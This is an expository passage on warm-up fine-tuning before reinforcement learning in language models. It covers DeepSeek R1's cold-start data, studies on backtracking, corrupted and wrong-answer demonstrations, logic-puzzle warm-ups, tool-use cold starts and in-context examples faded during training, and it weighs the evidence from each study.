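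R1-Zero was also weak outside mathematics, science and code. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The base model scored 58.6%, according to the supplement, so reinforcement learning may have made the model worse at following such instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares responses to general requests, R1-Zero won only 24.7% of comparisons.

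A developer could deal with some of these faults by rewarding the missing qualities directly. A program can check fairly easily which language a response is written in. A rule for clear, natural explanation is much harder to write, but a person can recognize a good explanation and rewrite a bad one. DeepSeek used demonstrations to teach the model to explain clearly and naturally.

### How DeepSeek made the cold-start examples

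DeepSeek collected thousands of varied reasoning problems and had R1-Zero attempt each one several times. Software discarded attempts with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. People then rewrote some of the surviving solutions in a more natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more solutions using these as examples, and people checked the results.

DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose assistant, also tidied the text, translating the reasoning into the language of the question where necessary and adding a short solution after it. For very easy questions, such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek gave V3 a few brief worked examples to keep its responses short. The final set contained thousands of demonstrations, though DeepSeek doesn't give an exact number.

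The company then trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the cold-start examples, which produced a model called Dev1.
2. It gave Dev1 reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language. This produced Dev2.
3. It sampled new solutions from Dev2, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned that on the combined set, which produced Dev3.
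4. It gave Dev3 more reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general requests, and released the result as R1.

Guo and colleagues report how each model performed. All the scores in the table are percentages, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
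| Dev1 | Cold start only | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Cold start, then reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3's training, then reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Dev1 scored 18.9 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME. Guo and colleagues call this a partial degradation in reasoning and attribute it to the small number of cold-start examples. DeepSeek trained Dev1 from the base model, not from R1-Zero, so the lower score does not mean that fine-tuning made R1-Zero worse. Dev1 scored about 43 points higher than the base model, which had scored 15.6%. Imitating a few thousand of R1-Zero's edited solutions gave Dev1 about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero had made through a long run of reinforcement learning.

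The cold start also brought most of the improvement in following instructions. The IF-Eval score rose from 46.6% for R1-Zero to 71.7% for Dev1. The reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that turned Dev1 into Dev2 hardly changed this score, but it raised the AIME score by 15 points.

### Was the cold start needed for reasoning?

R1-Zero learned to reason without a cold start, so a model does not always need one. DeepSeek also needed R1-Zero's correct solutions to build the cold start for R1, so the demonstrations in it passed on reasoning that reward had already produced.

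The evidence is mixed for a weaker version of the claim, that a cold start leads to better reasoning in the end. Dev2, which had both a cold start and reinforcement learning, scored 74.0% on AIME, slightly below R1-Zero. The gap is small for a test of 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On problems from a Chinese high-school olympiad, Dev2 scored 73.9%, the finished R1 scored 78.8%, and R1-Zero scored 88.1%. R1-Zero also had the best score of the five models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but Dev2 was clearly better than R1-Zero at programming.

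None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the cold start. R1-Zero and Dev2 had different amounts of reinforcement learning, and Dev2 had the extra reward for keeping to one language. A fair test would train two copies of the base model with the same problems, rewards and computing time, but give only one a cold start.

DeepSeek's stated reasons for using a cold start have changed somewhat. In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, it wrote that it wanted to avoid an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning. It also asked whether a few good examples could improve reasoning or speed up training, and how to make a model that was pleasant to use. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, the company calls the motivation "primarily product-driven, with a strong emphasis on enhancing user experience".

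The details of the examples fit this later explanation. DeepSeek found that users preferred reasoning that sounded like a person thinking. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, so the company wrote the new examples in the first person, and R1 used "I" more often. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style could lead users to trust the model too much, and says the vivid reasoning mostly reflects its engineers' choices and isn't a sign of humanlike intelligence. Phrases like "I wonder whether" in R1's reasoning are therefore weak evidence about how the model solves problems.

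The technical reasons may still have mattered. DeepSeek estimates that R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours to train and R1 took 41,000, with another 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. The cold start may have saved time by giving R1 a better starting point. However, the figure for R1 leaves out the GPU-hours used to train R1-Zero, which supplied the examples, and DeepSeek may have stopped R1's reinforcement learning earlier for other reasons.

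In the same supplement, DeepSeek calls both SFT and reinforcement learning "indispensable". This is consistent with R1-Zero's results because the company is talking about the whole product. It considers SFT important for creative writing and open-ended questions, where nobody can reliably score responses automatically. Training on reward alone can go wrong on such tasks, even in a model that has learned mathematics without a cold start.

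The readable style that the cold start gave the model was not permanent, either. DeepSeek studied this in a smaller model fine-tuned on the same cold-start data as R1. Without a reward for consistent language, the model mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning went on. With the reward, its language stayed consistent, and it did about as well in mathematics but slightly worse in programming.

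For a small model, demonstrations can be much more effective than reward. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same base model on the roughly 800,000 examples prepared for Dev3, without any reinforcement learning, it scored 72.6%. The smaller model could produce some successes by itself, but it learned more by imitating a larger model's successes. This method, called distillation, still requires training the larger model first, and that model's reasoning had come from reward.

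### Reward without pretraining: Minecraft and Go

A model that starts without pretraining may almost never do anything worth rewarding. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. They gave partial rewards for items needed along the way, beginning with wood. A model with random initial parameters still earned almost nothing and never learned to collect wood reliably.

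The researchers got much further by having the model learn from people first. Paid players recorded about 2,000 hours of play, including every key they pressed. The researchers trained a second model on these recordings to infer key presses from video, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online footage. They trained the main model to imitate that footage, with extra practice on the early part of the game. After reinforcement learning with the same rewards, the main model made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games.

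This doesn't conflict with R1-Zero's success. Online footage played roughly the same role for the Minecraft model as web text did for DeepSeek-V3-Base. Both models had imitated an enormous amount of human behavior before reinforcement learning began, and neither result suggests that reward alone could have trained them from random parameters.

The board game Go turned out to be learnable from random parameters, but DeepMind began with demonstrations when it trained its program AlphaGo. David Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo to predict moves in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against versions of itself. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

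A year later, Silver and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). The program was given the rules, started with random play, and learned only from games against itself. After three days it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so this match doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out human games. The researchers ran a closer comparison by training a network of the same design to imitate human players. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught one could beat it within a day. But the imitating network got no reinforcement learning afterward. AlphaGo Master, which had learned from human games and then from self-play, lost to a larger version of AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed inputs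 that Zero lacked, so the demonstrations weren't the only difference between them.

A program that learns Go by playing itself can be rewarded from the start because every game has a winner. Two random players each win about half the time, and as the program improves, so does its opponent. It also searches ahead before each move, which gives it guidance during the game as well as a result at the end. A mathematics problem, however, requires a correct solution no matter how bad the other attempts are, and a random string of tokens will almost never be correct.

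### What open-model developers do before reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is still the usual order. Lambert's survey of open models, which runs to April 2026, includes Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking, released that month for long tasks that use tools. Arcee trained it with SFT and reinforcement learning. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, with SFT and with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and on human preferences. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from February 2025, is an exception because it repeated R1-Zero's approach of applying reward directly to a base model.

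Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, give some general reasons for these stages, which Lambert lists without giving each developer's reasons. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning often needs a great deal of exploration. Small models that have learned only from web text usually don't reason step by step on their own, so developers fine-tune them on solutions from larger models. Combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning became more common in the papers from 2023 to 2025 that Jiang and colleagues reviewed.

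The case for a cold start is probably stronger for tool use than for mathematics. The web has many worked algebra problems but far fewer records of people using a particular set of tools in the exact format a developer's software expects. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that pretraining data seldom covers controlling devices or carrying out household tasks. A base model that solves 15% of contest problems might complete almost none of these tasks.

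Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Lambert reports that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used 5 to 14 times as much compute for generating text as for updating the model. If most of that text consists of failed attempts, a short round of SFT could easily save more compute than it uses.

Examples have also become easier to get. DeepSeek had to train R1-Zero before it could collect R1's cold-start solutions, but by June 2025 anyone could download OpenThoughts 3, a set of 1.2 million reasoning examples generated by an existing model, QwQ-32B. Developers still have to decide when to stop fine-tuning. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* reports that the fine-tuned model with the best test score is often not the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

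Many developers also filter the problems before reinforcement learning. They have the starting model attempt each problem several times and keep those it solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time, the same range *DRIFT* recommends. Lambert names seven reports that describe this, including those for Olmo 3 and Xiaomi's MiMo. Filtering prevents many wasted groups, but it can't teach the model to solve the problems it removes.

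Some developers try to raise the base rate even earlier by putting more mathematics and code into pretraining, as Xiaomi did for MiMo in 2025. Lambert concludes that the amount of this material limits how far reinforcement learning can go, which agrees with Bansal and colleagues' results on harder problems.

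## What the warm-up examples have to contain

DeepSeek kept only correct solutions for R1's cold start, and many developers still do the same. *TRACE* (2026), for example, describes a model that looks for causes by querying database tables. Its 1,200 warm-up examples came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers discarded every attempt that reached the wrong conclusion. But in several experiments, models warmed up on wrong solutions went on to learn about as much from reward as models warmed up on correct ones, so the examples must have supplied something other than right answers.

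### Why one model learned Countdown faster

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses the number game Countdown to study why reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. The player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game depends more on search than on mathematical knowledge. Four numbers allow up to 3,888 sequences of operations, though many give the same result.

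The researchers trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with PPO. A correct answer earned 1 and the right layout earned 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

To find out what Qwen was doing differently, the researchers had another language model count four behaviors in the responses:

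- verification, which means checking a result against what the problem requires
- backtracking, which means dropping an approach that has failed and trying another
- subgoal setting, which means breaking the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, which means working back from the target, for instance by looking for a number that divides it.

Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama continued to show little of any of the four. The larger Llama-3.1-70B generally showed more of these behaviors than the small Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

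Verification and backtracking are useful in Countdown because they let a model make several guesses in one response. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that can recognize a failure and make up to ten independent guesses succeeds about 65% of the time. But reward can't strengthen retrying if the model never does it.

### Warming up on chosen behaviors

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so comparing them couldn't show that the four behaviors caused Qwen's improvement. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried adding the behaviors to Llama. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown problems, told it which behaviors to use and which to avoid, and fine-tuned on 1,000 of the solutions. One dataset contained all four behaviors, another contained only backtracking, and three more combined backtracking with one other behavior. After a warm-up on examples with backtracking,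 Llama improved substantially during reinforcement learning and could match Qwen.

Two control datasets tested whether Llama just needed to write more before answering. One left the reasoning empty, and the other filled it with placeholder text as long as the reasoning in the dataset with all four behaviors. After training on either, Llama reached only about 30 to 35%, roughly the same as without a warm-up. Training on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviors it had started with.

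The researchers then made a version of the four-behavior dataset that contained only solutions with wrong answers. Llama did as well after this warm-up as after the one with correct solutions. A failed attempt at Countdown still shows how to try a combination, notice that it misses the target and go back. The result doesn't mean that any wrong text would work, because most of the arithmetic in the failed attempts was presumably sound and the examples came from the same game that Llama would later play for reward.

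After the warm-up on all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent, while backward chaining and subgoal setting declined. But each of the two that declined persisted when the examples had paired it only with backtracking. A developer may therefore not need to know in advance which behaviors a task rewards, as long as the examples include the useful ones. According to *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the limits on each update and on drift from the starting model make it hard for reinforcement learning to discover new patterns, which is a reason to include several behaviors.

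Examples made from Countdown problems might teach a model only to play Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages. They prepared two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviors and a control with few of them. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen if it had trained on the first set, but improved little if it had trained on the control. A larger Qwen model had rewritten both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with instructions to include the behaviors in the first, so Llama was learning partly from Qwen's writing as well as from the web pages.

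Studies of models that search for information offer some supporting evidence. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025), a warm-up that emphasized useful reasoning behaviors increased pass@8 and the number of search steps more than ordinary distillation did. The warmed-up model then reached a higher plateau during reinforcement learning than the base model did. The paper attributes this difference to the behaviors rather than to familiarity with the search tool's syntax.

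Reward doesn't always preserve written reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, and some checkpoints came to write only the final equation. When the researchers asked one of these to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems, while a model that had kept writing out its reasoning solved 98. The problems may have differed from those Gandhi and colleagues used, but Qwen could probably have scored higher than the 60% it reached in their experiment.

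### Corrupted solutions and three-line examples

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) damaged the reasoning in their examples much more deliberately. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. They sorted about 600 of the model's own wrong solutions into six types of error, then wrote a program that inserted errors of these types into correct solutions and carried the consequences through the rest of each solution.

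In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and six students have both. The correct solution doubles 6 to get 12, then multiplies by 3/2 to get 18 students in the class. A corrupted version multiplies 12 by 3 and then by 2 to get 72.

The researchers varied the type of error, whether it came in the first or last equation, and the proportion of examples affected. They also tried correct working with a wrong answer and wrong working with the correct answer. This produced 360 corrupted datasets, or 361 with the original. They fine-tuned the model on each dataset and then used GRPO with the true answers as the reward. Scores are pass@2, so a problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is correct.

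Fine-tuning on the correct solutions gave the model a score of 43.61%, compared with an average of 13.80% when every example was corrupted. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model averaged about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst of the 360 datasets led to a final score only 1.83 points below the result with the original solutions.

The recovery is surprising because at least one warm-up left the model scoring almost zero, well inside GRPO's "dead zone". The most damaging datasets tended to combine correct working with a wrong final answer, which suggests an explanation. A model that imitates such examples may solve the problem and then write down a different number. When it occasionally writes the right number, the reward strengthens a simple change that helps with every problem, so a few successes could improve its score a lot. Even if only one rollout in 5,000 succeeded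 at first, about 64 groups would contain a success over 40,000 steps of eight rollouts.

Accuracy before reinforcement learning had almost no correlation with accuracy afterward. But most of the final scores were close together, so there was little variation to predict.

Misra and colleagues then tried examples with almost no reasoning in them. In one, the question was "What is 655 + 115?", and the solution was a single line of working that gave the sum as 26, followed by 26 as the answer. These examples had the same layout as the longer GSM8K solutions.

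| Warm-up before GRPO | Accuracy afterward (pass@2) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.00% |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight three-line examples with correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight three-line examples with wrong sums | 69.30% |

The gap of more than eight points between the two sets of eight is probably noise, so it doesn't show that wrong sums are better than correct ones. The test has 1,319 problems, so luck in the test alone would seldom produce a gap that large, but two training runs can diverge for reasons unrelated to the sums. The researchers also tested sets of 16 to 256 three-line examples, and the best set with correct sums led to a score of 69.82%.

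The advantage over the full GSM8K solutions is more believable, because every set of three-line examples beat them, most by a wide margin. The researchers suggest that thousands of detailed solutions tie the model to one way of reasoning and limit what it tries later. But the amount of fine-tuning also differed, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the content.

Part of the warm-ups' advantage over no warm-up may come from better formatting. The checker accepted an answer only after a specific marker, and the model trained without a warm-up formatted its solutions poorly. With 32 attempts at each problem, that model solved 80.1% of them, so it could solve most of the problems at least occasionally. The warm-ups improved on this by less than ten points. Rescoring its answers with a more forgiving checker would show how much of the difference was due to formatting. The experiment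 also used a small model, OLMo-2-1B, and GSM8K problems, which are easy by current standards. A few badly chosen examples might do more harm on a task the model can barely do.

### How many mistakes to show

If backtracking is useful, a developer has to decide how much of it to put in the examples. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate solutions containing a chosen number of backtracks for three kinds of puzzle. Each backtrack is a wrong turn followed by a return to the last sound step.

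In Arc-1D, the easiest puzzle, the model has to infer a rule from how a few rows of numbers change, then apply it to a new row. The Countdown problems had four to six numbers, and the Sudoku boards had 30 to 60 empty cells. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after reinforcement learning.

| Backtracks in each warm-up example | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
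| No warm-up | 23.4 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| None | 90.1 | 38.9 | 14.4 |
| One | 86.9 | 69.7 | 0.0 |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 86.1 | 60.8 | 28.9 |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 84.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 |

The researchers conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking. The evidence is fairly good for Countdown, where one backtrack was best for all three of their main models and for Qwen3.5-2B, a newer model. It is weaker for Sudoku, where the 3B model solved nothing after examples with one or ten backtracks, but a 7B Qwen model scored 20.8% with one and 28.0% with ten. The zeros look more like failed training runs than a smooth effect of backtracking. Three tasks are also too few to establish a general relationship between difficulty and the amount of backtracking needed.

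In the Countdown results, a warm-up on solutions without backtracks left the model worse off than no warm-up at all. These solutions look perfect because they go straight to the target, but a model that imitates them gets no practice at recovering from a bad guess. Solutions with too many wrong turns were also harmful, perhaps because the model learned to make them.

On Arc-1D, accuracy rose from 23.4% without a warm-up to 90.1% with examples that contained no backtracks, and adding backtracks lowered it. The program that wrote the examples used a hand-made collection of rules, so the main benefit probably came from teaching the model which rules to look for.

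Cai and colleagues also ran a small test on MATH, a set of contest math problems. A model with half a billion parameters reached 20.78% accuracy when warmed up on ordinary solutions and 25.74% when warmed up on versions of them with one added error and correction. However, a stronger model had rewritten the second set, so its wording may account for some of the gain.

### Warming up on logic puzzles

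Some useful behaviors can also carry over from an unrelated task. *Warm Up Before You Train* (Shrestha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used Knights and Knaves puzzles, set on an island where everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver works out who is who from what the islanders say about each other. If Lucas says, "Emily is a knight or Emily is a knave," he must be a knight, because the statement is always true.

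The researchers had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write long solutions to 4,500 of these puzzles and kept the incorrect solutions. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-3B on the solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 100 problems from a different subject, or 50 for programming. The table compares this with reinforcement learning on the same problems without the warm-up, with all scores in percentages.

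| Subject | Base model | Puzzle warm-up only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.8 | 64.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 32.5 | 47.8 | 56.8 | 61.8 |
| Physics (MMLU-Pro) | 24.4 | 34.4 | 33.6 | 41.6 |
| History (MMLU-Pro) | 24.9 | 30.0 | 39.7 | 35.7 |

The puzzles contain no mathematics or programming, so the warm-up can't have taught the model facts about either. It more likely taught the model to reason at length and check its work. After the warm-up, its responses to MATH problems were more than twice as long on average. After both the warm-up and reinforcement learning, the model did about as well on MATH as a model that scored 63.2% after reinforcement learning alone on the full set of 7,500 problems.

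The researchers tested this explanation by fine-tuning the same model on short puzzle solutions written by a model not trained to reason at length. The fine-tuned model's MATH score fell to 11%. The drop fits their explanation, but the short solutions also came from a different teacher. Training settings may have mattered too, since a higher learning rate could make the model overfit even to the long solutions.

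The exception was history, where the model without the warm-up scored higher after reinforcement learning than the model with it, and wrote less than half as much. Many history questions test recall of facts, and long reasoning doesn't help much with that.

Very weak base models also gained little. The puzzles raised OLMo2-1B from 4.6% to 5.5% on MATH and left it at zero on the programming problems. Checking an answer helps only if the model can sometimes tell whether it is right.

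In *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a warm-up on text alone substantially improved a model's reasoning about problems with images. The researchers think the text examples were more complex than the image examples then available.

### Phrases that sound like self-correction

Words such as "wait" or "re-check" may not indicate useful reasoning, even though they make examples easy to select. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) looked for them in the responses of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, and found that they were already present before reinforcement learning. They were about twice as common in MM-Eureka, a version trained by reinforcement learning, but responses containing them were correct 18.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the original model.

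Those figures alone are weak evidence that self-correction doesn't help. A model may express doubt mainly on hard problems, where it would have done worse anyway. Training may also have led the model to express doubt on harder problems than before.

In a better test, the researchers then took 10,000 correct solutions with self-correction phrases and 10,000 random correct solutions, all from the same larger model. They fine-tuned a smaller model on each set, then trained it with GRPO. The model fine-tuned on the self-correction solutions did worse. Selecting for such phrases may have favored long or confused solutions, or the smaller model may have copied the phrases without learning when to use them.

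Gandhi and colleagues' examples showed a working procedure in which the model compared its result with a known target and tried again if they differed. An answer is harder to check when the model has misread a diagram, and writing "let me re-check" doesn't correct the misreading.

*Learning When to Look* (2025) reports a more favorable result with images. Its model reasoned better and showed all four of Gandhi and colleagues' behaviors more often than a model trained by reinforcement learning without the paper's two-stage cold start. But the models' training also differed in other ways, so the behaviors may not have caused the better reasoning.

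### When form is enough

Warm-up examples that teach only format can help a great deal if the model can already solve some of the problems but the reward program can't parse its answers. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a base model that often left out the tags marking its reasoning and answer, which made its rewards ambiguous. The researchers used fine-tuning mainly to fix the layout. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), the warm-up teaches a model to state each claim in a predictable place so that a program can check it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for getting the claims right.

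The solution still has to belong to the question. Cai and colleagues shuffled the solutions in their best backtracking examples, so that each question came with the solution to a different question. The layout and the backtracking were intact, but reinforcement learning hardly improved the model. In one response, the model wrote that a result "matches the problem statement" when it didn't. The model had learned from the shuffled examples to write solutions without using the question.

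Misra and colleagues' wrong sums didn't have this problem. An example that gave 655 + 115 as 26 still copied both numbers from the question into the working. Eight such examples are also very little training, so they probably left the model's ability to add mostly intact.

Warm-up examples need to show how to solve the problem when the model almost never succeeds even in the right format. Without a warm-up, Cai and colleagues' model got stuck at a reward of 0.1 on Sudoku, which was the bonus for correct formatting. It had learned the format but solved no puzzles, so the researchers couldn't collect correct solutions from its own attempts. The examples that worked came from a solver program and showed how to list the possible numbers for a cell, try one and go back after a contradiction.

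Sometimes the warm-up examples need to include a particular kind of step. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart, then correct the code in a second turn. The model learned to correct itself without any warm-up, though it scored about 1% lower than with the full one. But after a warm-up that contained only first turns, reinforcement learning didn't produce self-correction. The examples had improved the model's code but left it weak at continuing a conversation. Adding examples with a second turn solved the problem.

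Correct answers in the warm-up examples can still help. In the study of self-correction phrases, a 3B model averaged 50.84% on four visual mathematics tests after a warm-up on correct solutions followed by reinforcement learning. It averaged 50.00% with unfiltered solutions, 48.26% with only wrong ones, and 48.79% with no warm-up. These differences are small, but wrong solutions gave no advantage here, unlike in Countdown.

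A developer can find out with little effort which kind of help a model needs by fine-tuning it on a few examples of the layout and sampling many attempts at each problem. If some attempts succeed on most problems, reinforcement learning has enough successes to reward, and elaborate solutions in the examples may add little. If nearly all attempts fail, the examples should show a method that the model can carry out. In either case, it makes sense to filter out wrong answers if a program can do it, but paying people to correct every intermediate step is harder to justify.

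## Examples and partial solutions in the prompt during reinforcement learning

A developer with good worked examples can put them in the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The model then writes its own attempts, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that succeed. The developer eventually has to remove the examples, much as a dog trainer fades a lure, because users won't supply them. Some of this work began with models that use tools, where training with reward alone had sometimes made the desired behavior rarer.

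### When reward makes tool calls rarer

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools*, trained models to answer questions about pictures using four tools that find objects, zoom in, trace edges and estimate depth. They first skipped the cold start, as R1-Zero did, and the model called the tools less and less as training went on. They then added a cold start on about 1,500 examples of tool use written by GPT-4.1. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VepAgent*, saw the same decline in a model that predicts what will happen next in a video, and they also put SFT first. The model in *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* (2026), which looks for unusual events in videos, hardly ever called its tool for re-examining a clip. When it did, it often ignored the new frames and wrote a generic description.

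Here the model earns rewards, but for something else, whereas in a group where every rollout fails it earns none. Suppose four of eight rollouts call a tool and one of those four succeeds, while two of the four without a tool succeed. Under GRPO, the rollouts with a tool get an average advantage of about −0.26 and the others get about +0.26. The update makes tool calls rarer, even if, with some practice, the model would do better with the tool than without it.

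Zhou and colleagues suggest that the decline happened because the model could answer the questions without tools, and because the images that the tools returned didn't look like the ones in its earlier training. Their results for the larger of their two models fit the first explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% across eight sets of questions after the cold start and reinforcement learning with tools. A version trained by reinforcement learning without tools had the same average, so giving up the tools may have lowered its scores very little. The 3-billion-parameter model did benefit from tools, averaging 65.7% with them and 60.6% without.

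Search is different because a model can't find an unfamiliar fact by reasoning longer. In *InfoAgent* (2025), a model without a cold start called its search tool more often as reinforcement learning progressed, but still less often than a model with one. The model with a cold start also learned to try different queries instead of repeating the same ones.

A cold start usually helps with tool use. The model in *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) uses tools to check its answers about images. It scored 75.3% on one visual test after reinforcement learning alone, 77.9% after SFT alone and 83.8% after both. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* describes a web-search agent, WebSailor, that also ended up performing much better with a cold start.

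The examples have to show enough tool use, though. *ASTER* (2026) compared several warm-ups, including one on 22,000 examples with at most one tool call each and another on 4,000 examples with at least nine each. The smaller set led to more persistent tool use during reinforcement learning and to better solutions.

### Three examples, then two, then none

Long examples of tool use are expensive to collect. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used three. They took the questions from the web and had GPT-5.2 write the solutions, each with some reasoning, a search query, the search results and an answer. The prompt for every rollout described how to call the search engine and then gave all three examples.

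A language model tends to continue the pattern of the text in front of it. Three searches in the prompt therefore make another search more likely, without any change to the model's parameters. Training then proceeds in stages:

1. The software puts the three examples in front of each training question, samples eight rollouts and scores them.
2. GRPO makes the higher-scoring rollouts more probable. The update skips the text that the search engine returned, because the model didn't write it.
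3. After a number of steps, the developers reduce the number of examples and continue with a different portion of the training questions.
4. They repeat this until the prompt contains no examples.

The first stage strengthens searching after a prompt that already contains three searches, so the model may not search without those examples. When Ye and colleagues removed the last examples, the model's responses got shorter and then gradually longer again. The number of valid searches rose during this final stage, which is the best evidence that the model no longer needed the examples. The prompt presumably still described the search engine, so the model always had some help.

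The reward also encouraged searching, but only slightly. A correct answer added 0.8 to the reward and a perfect format added 0.2. The format score started at 1 and lost points for each fault, including 0.5 for failing to mark an answer and 0.1 for not searching. Since the format score was multiplied by 0.2, not searching lowered the total reward by 0.02.

Even a penalty this small can matter, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. When all eight rollouts give wrong answers in an otherwise perfect format, the penalty alone determines which ones become more probable. Zhou and colleagues' reward had no such penalty, so it is hard to say how much the examples, rather than the penalty, kept Ye and colleagues' model searching.

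### How good is the evidence?

Ye and colleagues compare their method, ICRL, with O²-Searcher, another team's search model that had SFT before reinforcement learning. Both used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The scores are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Dataset | ICRL (no SFT) | O²-Searcher (SFT first) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 72.6 | 59.7 |
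| HotpotQA | 35.4 | 38.8 |
| 2Wiki | 39.2 | 37.4 |
| Musique | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Bamboogle | 33.6 | 34.4 |
| Average | 40.16 | 37.26 |

According to the paper's text, ICRL won on four of the five datasets, but the table shows it won on three. Almost all of the difference between ICRL's average and O²-Searcher's comes from TriviaQA. On the other four datasets, ICRL averages about 32.1% and O²-Searcher about 31.7%.

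The TriviaQA comparison may not be fair either. Ye and colleagues tested up to 500 questions from each dataset. With 500 questions, each is worth 0.2 points, so a single test can't produce a score of 59.7%. O²-Searcher's result presumably came from a different set of questions.

The paper also describes its search engine inconsistently. According to one passage, all the models got live Google results through a service called Serper, but according to another, the software used BM25, a method that ranks documents by matching keywords. Answers to trivia questions are easy to find on the open web, so a model using Google could beat one searching a fixed collection even if both were equally good at searching.

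With a 7-billion-parameter model, ICRL averaged 49.1% and Search-R1 averaged 38.2%. Search-R1 learned to search by reinforcement learning without a cold start or examples in the prompt, so this comparison tells us more about the effect of the examples, though the same doubts about the search engine apply. Ye and colleagues don't report results from their own training when it starts with no examples, which would have been the cleanest test.

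They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve contest problems by writing and running code. It scored 64.1% on AIME 2024 and 51.7% on AIME 2025. ReTool, which starts with SFT, scored 67.0% and 49.3%. Each exam has only 30 problems, so neither method is clearly better. Even if three examples only did about as well as a cold start, the result would be useful because they take almost no effort to make.

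### An extra stage of fading

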